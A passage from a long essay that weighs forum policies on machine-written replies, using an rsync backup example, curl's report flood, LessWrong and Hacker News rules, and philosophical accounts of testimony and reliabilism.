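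Their other mechanism is proof of knowledge, in which someone shows an ability by doing something that would be very hard without it. Explaining how `--exclude` affects `--delete` used to be good evidence that a person could answer other questions about rsync, but now someone who pastes in a machine-written explanation may know nothing else about the program.

Some evidence suggests that such signals have weakened outside forums. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Galdin and Silbert that generative AI had made tailored job applications less informative and employers worse at identifying the stronger workers. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people who review pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code. When asked what would make a newcomer's AI-assisted request credible, 82% gave high ratings to a professional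 response to feedback, 81% to proper evidence of testing, and only 23% to an active profile on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code. The most common reason for putting off an AI-written request was a vague or generic description, which 65% chose. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that reviewers have started looking for signs of effort that are harder to generate.

Kostakos (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same problem in *Ignore the Writing*, arguing that academic reviewers should largely ignore the writing because fluent prose is now available on demand. A forum could similarly give priority to answers that include the log of a trial run. This would help reviewers choose what to check first, though an LLM can also invent a log.

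Strangers lose most when readers can no longer see the effort behind a post. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that mental proofs matter most where people are anonymous or have no reputation yet, as on many forums. In the economic model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), writing gets easier while the attention available for checking stays fixed, so readers ration their attention by reputation. A newcomer who spends an evening testing rsync and writing up the results may therefore get no readers, because regular members assume the post came from a chatbot. A rule against machine-written replies could protect that newcomer if the forum could enforce it.

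But some people may be better off without the old signal. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that signalling can be wasteful and can put some participants at a disadvantage, though they leave open when losing it would be an improvement. Fluent English was always a poor test of whether someone understood rsync, since the administrator who thinks in Portuguese would have failed it despite understanding the tool.

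### Asking posters for effort

Martsinovich blames people for the problem, since a chatbot writes only when somebody asks it to, and a person has to pass the output on. The essay proposes as a rule of etiquette that people share AI output only if they have adopted it as their own or the recipient has agreed to receive it. Under this rule, it is rude to paste in "I asked ChatGPT" and its answer, but fine to offer to send a log of a useful chat.

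In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern sets a similar standard for LessWrong, which adopted a policy like it in March 2025. Gwern argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. People who post a machine's text as a response should first check that its references exist and support its claims, and fix its mistakes. Gwern regards anything less as spam, to be downvoted and banned, and points out that readers can paste a question into a chatbot themselves. Gwern does allow a labelled sample meant to show what a model would write, though Martsinovich might still find it rude if nobody had asked for it. The backup reply fails both standards because the poster added nothing and did not check the text.

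Effort is an imperfect measure of a reply's worth. An experienced administrator can type "unplugged drive plus `--delete` empties your backup" in ten seconds, and a conscientious beginner can spend an afternoon on an answer that is wrong. Readers care about effort partly because it predicts quality and partly because they resent doing work that the writer skipped. One reviewer in the survey by Rahman and colleagues complained of AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of the 128 people in the survey whose comments on unequal effort the researchers could classify, 73 said they gave more time to contributors who had visibly put in work themselves. Another 22 thought reviewers should consider only quality, correctness and ownership, whatever tool the contributor had used.

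### Would votes, limits or penalties be enough?

Forums already have ways to deal with bad posts, regardless of who or what wrote them. If votes, posting limits and penalties can control the volume, a forum has less reason to reject good machine-written answers along with the bad.

Votes spread the work over many readers, but they help only if enough voters can tell a right answer from one that looks right. Penalties also work only if somebody finds the bad answers first. In the backlog example, the reviewers check about 11% of what arrives, so a poster who cares only about gain will keep posting bad answers unless the penalty for being caught is more than eight times the benefit of getting away with it.

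Posting limits work well when a few people post a great deal. If ten accounts produced all 1,000 generated answers, a limit of two answers a week would cut them to 20, and reviewers could handle the new total of 120. The limit would have no effect if 1,000 people had each pasted in one answer. Stack Overflow's moderators described "a large number of people" posting a lot of answers, so limits might have helped them somewhat. But a limit low enough to stop most of the generated answers would also restrict experts who answer dozens of questions a week.

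Penalties and limits also depend on people not being able to replace their accounts easily. At curl, a file-transfer program founded by Daniel Stenberg, outsiders who were banned for their security reports could open a new account the next day. LWN reports that Stenberg also added a form on which reporters had to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped a little. Early in 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports because so many were worthless. Stack Overflow's sanctions on users have the same weakness, so curl's experience is evidence against bans as well as the alternatives.

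Another approach is to make posting harder again, through fees or required work. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a 2026 model by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in scientific submissions. A forum that charged volunteers to answer questions would soon lose them, but it could ask them for work instead. Of the code reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, 56% would require newcomers they suspected of using AI to show that they understood their change before anyone reviewed it. When the researchers asked for new rules, a third of the 171 usable responses included a requirement for evidence suited to the kind of change, and 30 included limits on volume, such as a cap on how many AI-written requests one person could have open. Most software projects with a policy on AI have not banned it. An analysis by Hora and Robbes, which the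 same paper cites, found 118 such policies among 1,000 popular projects, and 78% of them permitted AI-assisted contributions.

Defenders of machine-written replies also point out that human spam takes little effort to produce. Copying a paragraph from a blog without reading it takes little effort too. But most spam advertises something and ignores the question, so a moderator who knows nothing about rsync can delete it in seconds. A machine-written reply addresses the question. It is more like a reply from a member who guesses confidently at everything, and typing used to limit how many of those one person could post. The defenders are still right about consistency, because a forum that rejects ChatGPT's answers for being unchecked and taking little effort has the same reason to reject the paragraph copied from a blog.

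### If the answers get better

The 2022 ban was based on the premise that ChatGPT was often wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that premise but does not reduce the volume. Suppose that 95% of the 1,000 generated answers are right, along with 80% of the 100 human ones. The backlog still grows by 980 a week. About 62 wrong answers a week now go unchecked, compared with about 463 when half the generated answers were wrong, and none before the generated answers arrived. A reader who picks an answer from this forum has roughly a 6% chance of getting a wrong one. That is worse than on a forum whose reviewers check everything, but much better than the 20% on one where people write all the answers and nobody checks them. When generated answers are this accurate, a backlog of unchecked answers does less harm, and it is less clear that reviewers need to check each one.

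Submissions to curl later improved while their volume rose. In March 2026 good reports replaced the worthless ones, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Almost every report by then involved AI. The project confirmed 15–16% of them as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. On one day in May the project received 18, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. Somebody has to verify each claim and judge its importance, and if the flaw is real, also write a patch and an advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they come in, and that this work now took up almost every day.

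So good submissions can overwhelm reviewers too. But a rule against machine-written reports would have excluded nearly all of the useful ones, and Stenberg doesn't care which tools reporters use. Instead, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports from anyone for all of July 2026. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while, in a post collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). By October the project was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including its first of high severity since 2023. Unlike security reports, forum answers can often be tested by the asker without waiting for a reviewer. But on forums too, a shortage of reviewers is a reason to limit how much people submit, and a reason to single out machine-written text only if that text is worse, or harder to check, than the rest.

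Whether reviewers are short of time also depends on how many of them remain. Stack Overflow received 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), which attributes the decline to both AI and the site's strict treatment of newcomers. With so few questions, a flood like the one in 2022 is unlikely to happen there again. But the site's experts are leaving too. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, as The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports. If the reviewers in the backlog example lost half of their 20 hours, they could check only 60 answers a week and would fall behind by 40 even if nobody posted answers from ChatGPT.

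## The case that a reply needs a person who stands behind it

Suppose a quiet forum gets one machine-written reply a week, and its members have time to check it. The argument from volume wouldn't count against that reply, but TsviBT's argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* would. TsviBT thinks readers care mainly about the mind that produced the words, and that in 2025 LLM text had no such mind behind it. TsviBT concludes that people shouldn't share or read LLM text as though someone had written it.

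### What readers want from a speaker

On this account, a person who asserts something on a forum also implies that they believe it, that they formed the belief in a way that usually leads to the truth, and that they will keep thinking about it if anyone asks. Readers rely on this because they can't easily check most of what others tell them.

A speaker also puts some of their reputation at risk. Readers keep a rough record of who has been right, on which subjects and how firmly they spoke. A member who gives bad advice about rsync loses some credibility on that subject, which gives members a reason to be careful. TsviBT compares anyone who later dismisses a mistake as "just LLM text" to someone falsifying their accounts.

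Readers can also question the person behind a reply. If a member writes "I ran this with the drive unplugged and lost my backup", readers can ask which options they used or what they are least sure about. A poster who got the same sentence from ChatGPT can only add more of its output. A person who later finds a mistake in their reply can also come back and correct it.

Some commenters on the essay thought it underrated the models. One pointed out that GPT-5 wrote code and corrected itself while working on a hard task, and that a current system could run the test with two scratch folders. TsviBT replied that models still lacked the deeper thinking that creates new concepts. But the essay's argument doesn't depend on whether models can think this way. TsviBT argues that even if an LLM has a mind, its text is still not the poster's testimony.

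This is why two identical texts can deserve different treatment. When a member writes about losing a backup, the sentence reports something that happened, which it doesn't if ChatGPT invented it. In Yudkowsky's example of the geologist and the teenager, a listener could check the arguments, so it no longer mattered who made them. A report of a personal experience contains no argument to check, so the reader has to consider who is reporting it.

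Readers also need to know whether several reports come from one source. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Suppose the person asking about rsync thinks it 50% likely that an empty source deletes nothing, and five members then say so. If each member checked independently, and each was four times as likely to say so if it was true as if it was false, the odds that it is true rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If all five copied one equally reliable ChatGPT answer, the odds are only 4 to 1. Members who copy the same blog post create the same problem, but readers can discover it if those members name the blog.

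### A dilemma for the poster

TsviBT also poses a dilemma for anyone about to post LLM text that contains something surprising. If they haven't investigated it thoroughly, they don't know it is correct and shouldn't post it. If they have, they could write something better themselves, even if only a stream of thought. If the text contains nothing surprising, TsviBT asks why they would post it at all.

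The poster in the backup case hadn't investigated, so the first half of the dilemma applies to the false claim about the empty folder. But someone who doesn't know rsync has no reason to find that claim more surprising than the nine true ones. To follow TsviBT's advice, the poster would have had to check all ten claims.

The second half is less convincing. The administrator who thinks in Portuguese might still write a less clear English reply than an LLM could from the same points. TsviBT would prefer the administrator's clumsier reply, because a person's choice of words shows how they think, and readers can often work out what a struggling writer meant. That is a good reason on a site where people develop ideas together, but someone about to run a script that could erase their photographs may care more about clarity.

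Whether a text is surprising also depends on the reader. Any manual explains that `--dry-run` changes no files, but the asker may not know that. TsviBT would rather see the prompt than the output, and an asker with a one-line question could put it to a chatbot directly. But one commenter noted that readers can't reproduce the result of a long exchange with an AI without its context.

### The testimony gap

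TsviBT's argument is largely about what readers want from one another. The philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue for something stronger, that a machine's output can't justify a belief unless a person takes responsibility for it. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its output.
2. Asserting a claim is an action, and whoever does it becomes responsible for defending the claim.
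3. A machine therefore can't assert anything, and its output isn't testimony.
4. Output that isn't testimony gives nobody, by itself, a reason for belief or action.
5. A person can make the output usable as a reason by vouching for it.
6. Machine output therefore justifies belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the premise that machines aren't morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that a responsible being must be able to feel remorse and be an appropriate target of punishment. People recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies, so they couldn't tell whether something like a filing cabinet felt any. Sparrow and Flenady grant that this view is controversial, but their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

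The account of assertion comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. They also owe reasons to anyone who challenges them. Some commitments are practical. If a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't understand that this means getting out, the child doesn't really mean it. Likewise, a forum member who asserts that an empty source deletes nothing should be willing to leave their own script running with the drive unplugged.

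It is harder to accept that a reply gives no reason for belief just because it isn't testimony. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener may infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. But the parrot isn't making a claim it could defend, so Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk. People can rely on it after observing that it tracks the facts, but they are then responsible for relying on it. Users seldom notice that a machine can't vouch for its own output, because a designer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine already.

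The parrot example suggests that output can be evidence even if nobody has vouched for it to the listener. An asker who has checked ChatGPT's answers to fifty earlier rsync questions and found nearly all of them right has some reason to believe the next one. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the asker is now the responsible person. They accept that a machine's record may be enough, without a full explanation of how it works, if the person who observed it has a reputation for sound judgement. But then their argument shows that somebody must answer for relying on the output, not that it must be the poster, who could write "this is from ChatGPT and I haven't checked it" and leave the decision to the asker.

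They also hold that machine output has no conceptual content, which would make it rather odd to vouch for. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disagrees, pointing out that developers who want honest chatbots already assume that the output can be true or false. People arguing over the backup reply assume this too, since its last claim couldn't be false if it meant nothing. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) suggests that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training will preserve general patterns of language more consistently than facts about who said something or what counted against it. A model might therefore learn how administrators describe deletion, but not which of them tested it and which were later corrected.

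Vouching has limits. Sparrow and Flenady warn that people may unfairly blame someone for machine output that person never endorsed or couldn't check. If others dispute an answer that someone has vouched for, "the machine said so" is merely an excuse. A community can also decide later that its trust in a machine was irresponsible, much as judges can revise earlier rulings, so the gap can only be "plastered over".

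### AI testimony as a separate category

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, starts from the fact that people learn things from machines that talk. A driver who hears the car's navigation system announce that road 31 is closed believes it. Freiman thinks neither theories of instruments nor theories of testimony fit such cases. Theories of instruments deal with signs and readings, whereas a chatbot produces sentences, and theories of testimony assume that the source is a person.

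That assumption has three parts. A testifier must intend to tell somebody something, must be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust in the sense that allows betrayal. A bridge can collapse under someone, but it can't betray them. Freiman agrees that machines lack all three qualities, and proposes "AI-testimony" as a category that doesn't require them. It has three conditions:

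- The output states a proposition, or lets the hearer infer one.
- An AI generated it, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person.

A recorded railway announcement fails the second condition because no AI generated its content. A text message from Freiman's brother also fails it, even if a phone reads it aloud.

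If the asker had put the question to ChatGPT directly, the answer would have met all three conditions. The pasted reply seems to fail the second, because the poster chose and delivered the text. Unless the poster adopts the reply, it is closer to hearsay and isn't the poster's testimony about rsync. A poster who writes "ChatGPT gave me this answer" is giving ordinary human testimony, but only about ChatGPT's output.

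Freiman would trace responsibility for AI testimony to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how to divide it among them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that a chatbot can be treated as a human's proxy. Löhr thinks responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility. *Chatting with Bots* rejects the proxy view and classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", a category based on how assertion develops. Whichever of these views an asker accepts, they still have to find out whether the answer is right.

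### Do readers need the writer?

Readers often want to know about the world and have little interest in the writer. A comment on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. If both turned out to be LLM output, the interviews would be worthless, but the number would be as valuable as before because anyone could check it, as with a machine-checked proof.

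The question about rsync is closer to the number, since the asker can test the answer, while "Which backup program has let you down?" is closer to the interviews. TsviBT's argument is therefore much stronger for replies that report experiences, or make judgements readers can't check, than for instructions they can safely try.

People often fall short of TsviBT's standard too. Many forum accounts are anonymous, and plenty of members never return to a thread. JenniferRM, commenting on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, thought humans were terrible at testimony by default, and found that accepting a Google AI answer would have led to much the same conclusion far faster than reading human sources. TsviBT's essay acknowledges some human failings, such as passing on the news that somebody had deciphered the Voynich manuscript, a mysterious medieval book, when similar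 stories had appeared about a dozen times before. This objection extends the complaint to careless people more than it defends the pasted reply.

Most real cases also mix human and machine work. A LessWrong member called Buck had Claude write a post and then edited it substantially. The post included a memory of being online unsupervised as a teenager, which would have been false testimony if Claude had invented it. Buck later published the original draft, which contained the memory word for word. Willison's policy, described in a March 2026 note, is to personally write anything on the blog that expresses opinions or uses "I". Willison lets an LLM draft documentation for a program but removes sentences about why the program has a particular design, because the LLM made those reasons up.

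### Can a poster adopt the text?

If the problem is that nobody answers for machine-written text, the poster could agree to answer for it. In December 2022, a Hacker News member called mhb argued in a discussion with dang, the site's moderator, that a trusted member who posts GPT's text vouches for it and loses trust if it is wrong, wherever it came from. TsviBT concedes part of this, saying that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text.

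However, a poster doesn't learn anything about rsync by putting their reputation at risk. Suppose the poster adds "I stand by this", and the asker wants to know why an empty folder is safe. A poster who has tested the script can answer, and will probably have found the mistake, but one who has only read the reply and found it plausible can't. The compiler project LLVM included this distinction in a draft rule for code, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, which requires contributors to review what they submit and be ready to answer questions about it. They should never be in the position of saying "I don't know, an LLM did it".

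In a July 2026 discussion with dang, a member called tlb suggested that readers paste an AI-written article into a chatbot and ask it their questions, since it would answer in seconds and a human author might take days or never reply. Another member, grayclhn, had reviewed hundreds of AI-written documents at work and disagreed. A chatbot can explain the subject, but usually not why the author left out an alternative. When a document has a gap, grayclhn can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or just failed to proofread. Another explanation might be enough for a reader with a question about rsync, but a colleague trying to help the author learn needs to know what the author thought.

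### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong's March 2025 policy tried to make people stand behind what they posted. Established users could use AI help if they vouched for the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. They could also put labelled LLM text in collapsible sections. According to the announcement of the next policy, the condition about style made the rules a ban in practice, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

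The policy that replaced it in March 2026 draws on TsviBT's essay but doesn't require readers to agree that LLMs lack minds. Its reasoning applies whenever the named author didn't write the words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident of it. LLM editing can cause the same problem by adding qualifications or swapping words without the author noticing.

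"LLM output" must now go in a block that names the model. The term covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and human text that an LLM substantially revised. It excludes light editing, code, and text in a person's own words about facts or arguments that an LLM helped them find. The moderators also said they would automatically reject posts if the text outside these blocks scored too high on an AI-text detector.

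So if the poster in the backup case wrote a LessWrong post, the pasted answer would need a block, but the same ten claims rewritten by hand would not. Brad West saw this weakness in rules about who drafted the words. One LessWrong member likewise cared far more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the wording.

Moderators disagreed about what the rule should protect. Oliver Habryka wanted posts to remain testimony. Writers on the site often mention that something surprised them or felt wrong, and Habryka thought that if an LLM had invented those reactions, editing usually couldn't fix the post. A label such as "50% AI-written" wouldn't help, because readers still couldn't tell which reactions were real. Raemon, another moderator, cared more about writers promising that each statement is interesting and a worthwhile part of the conversation, whether or not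 it is their own opinion. Raemon would have made the blocks look more like quotations, so that people skimming a post didn't mistake them for its main text.

Nanda dictates drafts, has Google's Gemini rewrite them, and then edits the result. Nanda feared that the policy would put several popular posts into blocks that readers would take for rubbish, and suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood behind a piece as firmly as one they had written unaided. Habryka agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but didn't trust people to judge whether they met it. Even users with high karma, the site's measure of reputation, had been getting it wrong. Habryka suggested that such authors ask the moderators to check a post before publication. The moderators had no objection to Nanda's existing posts, so Nanda asked them to reword the policy, which seemed to forbid such posts.

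JenniferRM proposed giving LLMs their own accounts, where they could gain or lose karma and members could hold them "to account for bullshit, just like you would with people". This would at least give readers a record to consult. Sparrow and Flenady would presumably answer that losing karma doesn't make a model responsible, since nothing suggests that it would feel remorse.

### Conversation between humans on Hacker News

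The Hacker News guideline is much shorter: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." It dates from March 2026, but the idea is older than ChatGPT. When someone asked in August 2020 about comments made with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, dang replied that the site didn't allow bots and that its threads were for human conversation. In 2025 dang was still reluctant to add this to the written guidelines, partly because the technology was changing fast and members were handling the problem well. That December, a member posted *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*, complaining that long generated texts got in the way of reading real people.

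According to dang, the ban on AI editing was there to protect people who struggle with English, although it looks hard on them. Some had used ChatGPT to fix the grammar in a comment, and other members had attacked them for it. dang wanted to warn others before this happened to them, and promised to apply the rule with care. Members were still unsure where the line was, and one asked whether getting synonyms from an AI would count. Another, BeetleB, pointed out that nobody notices the many comments in which an LLM has only corrected a typo. A moderator who judges AI editing by the comments that attract complaints will therefore see mostly the bad cases. Protecting people this way also means accepting other members' hostility and working around it.

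*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* calls it a genetic fallacy to dismiss an insightful comment because AI helped with it. That objection would hold if the moderators inferred that the comment was wrong, but the rule is about who takes part, as when a chess tournament bars computers that play better than any of the entrants. In July 2026 dang said there was no such rule yet for the articles that members link to, though many readers discounted those that seemed machine-written.

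The rule would therefore survive even if chatbots never made a mistake. Stack Overflow's original complaint about wrong answers would no longer apply, and a ban would deprive an asker on a computing forum of a correct answer, but Hacker News would still have its reason for excluding the chatbot. In December 2022 dang briefly suggested otherwise, writing that if humans ever couldn't write better comments than ChatGPT, "it won't matter", but soon added a correction saying that it would just be a different problem.

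## The case for relying on sources that are usually right

Hacker News can exclude chatbots regardless of how often they are right. Someone with a question about rsync has good reason to consider their accuracy, though, because people rely every day on sources whose claims they never check. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, begin with someone who notices a strange mark on their leg. Most people know no dermatology, so they see a dermatologist and accept the diagnosis. Someone who looks up a date in an encyclopedia rarely looks for a second source. Even the philosopher Magnus, who is wary of chatbots in *On trusting chatbots*, believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, because the website is good enough for ordinary purposes even though it could be wrong.

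Defenders of machine-written replies can argue that sceptics hold ChatGPT to a standard that nobody applies to sources that are usually right. If ChatGPT is right about as often as those sources, readers may rely on it in the same way.

### What it would cost to check everything

A person who believed only what they had checked would know very little, because nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers think testimony may be the only way to acquire the breadth of knowledge people usually think they have. Checking also tends to involve more testimony. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who confirms Alice's reports by asking Bill must then find out whether Bill is reliable, perhaps from Carly, and will either end up back at Alice or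 keep asking people forever. Similarly, an asker who compares the backup reply with the rsync manual still trusts whoever wrote the manual. The test with two scratch folders avoids this problem, but few questions can be tested that way.

Checking something yourself can also give a worse result than trusting someone else. Álvarez and Espinosa quote the philosopher John Hardwig's view that beliefs based on testimony are often better than beliefs based on direct evidence. A patient who studied the mark with a magnifying glass and a textbook would probably judge it less accurately than the dermatologist.

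*Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk of error (having false beliefs) from the risk of ignorance (lacking true ones). Suppose someone has 100 questions, a source that is right 95% of the time, and one hour for checks that take 10 minutes each. If they believe only what they have checked, they end the hour with at most six true beliefs. If they believe every answer, they have about 95 true beliefs and five false ones, and they can still spend the hour checking the six answers that matter most. Refusing to believe unchecked answers is better only if the false beliefs would do a great deal of harm.

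Following the philosopher Don Fallis's work on Wikipedia, Clark and colleagues also say that a source can have virtues besides reliability, such as power (the range of questions it can answer) and speed (how quickly it answers them). They think few libraries or search engines can compete with LLMs on either. But they suggest that documentation may be more reliable for the details of how to implement something in a program. What rsync does with an empty source folder is one such detail.

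### Reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gave the classic argument for reliabilism. Goldman noticed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, produce errors much of the time, while good ones, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly produce truths. Goldman therefore proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process that caused it produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it from a great distance, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

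A belief-forming process does not have to be perfect to justify a belief, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman left vague how often the process must produce true beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds only that it must presumably be well over half the time. The believer also does not have to be able to state a justification. A person who once had excellent evidence for a belief but has since forgotten that evidence may still be justified in holding the belief.

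If believing ChatGPT's answers about rsync produces true beliefs 95% of the time, then on this view an asker who believes all ten claims in the backup reply is justified in believing each of them, including the false one about the empty folder. It doesn't matter that nobody vouches for the text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Goldman for the view that an AI system that reliably tracks the truth can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions. People likewise believe a thermometer's readings, although it has no understanding or intentions.

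But the asker may have no idea how reliable the answers are. The philosopher Laurence BonJour made a well-known objection to reliabilism using an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York, yet most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. An asker who believes a pasted reply without knowing how often such replies are right is in a similar position, and is lucky if they usually are.

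Some reliabilists respond that people keep mental lists of processes they think are reliable or unreliable, and call a belief justified if it came from a process on the reliable list. Clairvoyance may be on neither list, but it resembles telekinesis, which may well be on the unreliable list, so people judge Norman's belief unjustified. Forum members have had very different experiences with ChatGPT, so they put it on different lists. This may explain why two sensible people can each find the other's attitude to a pasted reply obviously wrong.

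Goldman also considered believers who have evidence against their beliefs. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven years old. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia and later made these memories up. Jones ignores what they say. Goldman thought Jones's beliefs were no longer justified, because he had a reliable way of reconsidering them and did not use it. Goldman thought people should recall the evidence they already have and think through what it implies, but did not always have to gather more. By this standard, the asker can believe the reply without first running the scratch-folder test. But if they remember seeing chatbots get rsync's odd cases wrong, they can't ignore that when the sceptic writes "that's ChatGPT".

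### Default trust and the demand for reasons

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that trusting others was part of human nature. In a 1764 passage quoted in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010), he described two matching natural tendencies. The first is to speak the truth, and Reid wrote of even the greatest liars that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". The second is to believe what others tell us, which is unlimited in children until they meet with deceit. Diller restates the second as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people learn to override in particular circumstances.

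Later philosophers defended trusting what others say with less appeal to nature. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that testimony is a source of knowledge alongside perception, memory and reasoning, since "Jones told me" can be as good an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw it". Tyler Burge argued that a person may accept any intelligible message that presents something as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, because an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, and rational sources are normally a guide to the truth.

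Default trust seems to entitle the asker to believe the backup reply until someone gives a reason for doubt. Clark and colleagues suggest that people who read an LLM's uncited claims probably rely on this kind of trust. But the arguments for default trust are about human speakers. Reid thought that lying goes against human nature and that nobody lies without some temptation, whereas a language model can produce a falsehood as easily as a truth. Burge's inference from intelligibility is also weaker for a system whose text is intelligible whether or not it is right. A defender could reply that models learn from human writing, most of which is sincere, and so inherit some of its reliability. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how good the answers are, and it would need evidence.

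David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that people believe reports only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Experience has shown them that most people have decent memories, prefer to tell the truth and feel shame when caught in a lie. A chatbot feels no shame, but it could still pass Hume's test if its reports matched the facts often enough. For Hume, a hundred successes and fifty failures leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred successes and one failure give a fairly strong assurance. By that standard, someone who had checked 101 of ChatGPT's answers about rsync and found a single error would have reason to believe the next one. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got the right diagnosis. To judge ChatGPT's reliability from this case, Hume would have wanted to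 know how many other parents had tried the same thing and what they were told.

Hume also considered a witness's manner, and was suspicious of those who hesitated or insisted too violently. The wording of the backup reply is neither hesitant nor too insistent, even in its false claim.

Elizabeth Fricker, a modern philosopher in Hume's tradition, objects to treating testimony as a single category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends, who are very reliable about which music they like but may be much less reliable about politics. A version of Hume's view that answers this objection requires hearers to have reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this subject and this occasion, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. In one of Fricker's examples, a reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website,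 but would still be gullible to believe them.

A pasted reply from an unknown member is closer to the blogger's post than to a dermatologist's diagnosis. To meet Fricker's standard, the asker would need to know which system wrote it and how well that system answers unusual questions about rsync, not just that "ChatGPT is usually right". Critics think this standard is too strict, because a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. But the traveller knows that local people tend to know their own streets and that a mistake would mean only a few extra minutes of walking.

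### When a check is worth making

The traveller's case suggests a practical rule. A check is worth making when

chance of error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and takes 10 minutes to check. If a wrong answer would waste an hour, trusting it unchecked loses 3 minutes on average, which is less than the check would take. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, the average loss is 30 minutes, so checking saves time. The break-even point is an error that would waste 3 hours and 20 minutes.

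This calculation assumes that the check catches every error, and in time to prevent the whole loss. If it catches only some errors, the left-hand side must be multiplied by the share it catches. When ten hours are at stake, a check that finds half of all errors saves 15 minutes on average, so it is still worth the 10 minutes it takes. A check that finds only a quarter saves 7.5 minutes and isn't worth making. Reading the backup reply a second time might well be this less effective kind of check. A check can also raise false alarms, so the time an asker wastes by rejecting a correct answer must be added to the right-hand side.

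The rule doesn't require anyone to verify all ten claims in the backup reply. A mistake about `--max-delete` does no harm if the asker never uses that option, but one about the empty folder could destroy the only other copy of their files. If the asker would work 1,000 hours to get the files back, a 10-minute test is worthwhile even if the chance of losing them is only 1 in 5,000. So even someone who trusts ChatGPT a lot should test the claim about the empty folder before leaving the script to run every night.

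The rule also treats people and machines alike. If a forum member is right 80% of the time, a reader should check that member's unexplained answers more readily than those of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. A sceptic can fairly dispute whether the chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time.

### What a 95% average can hide

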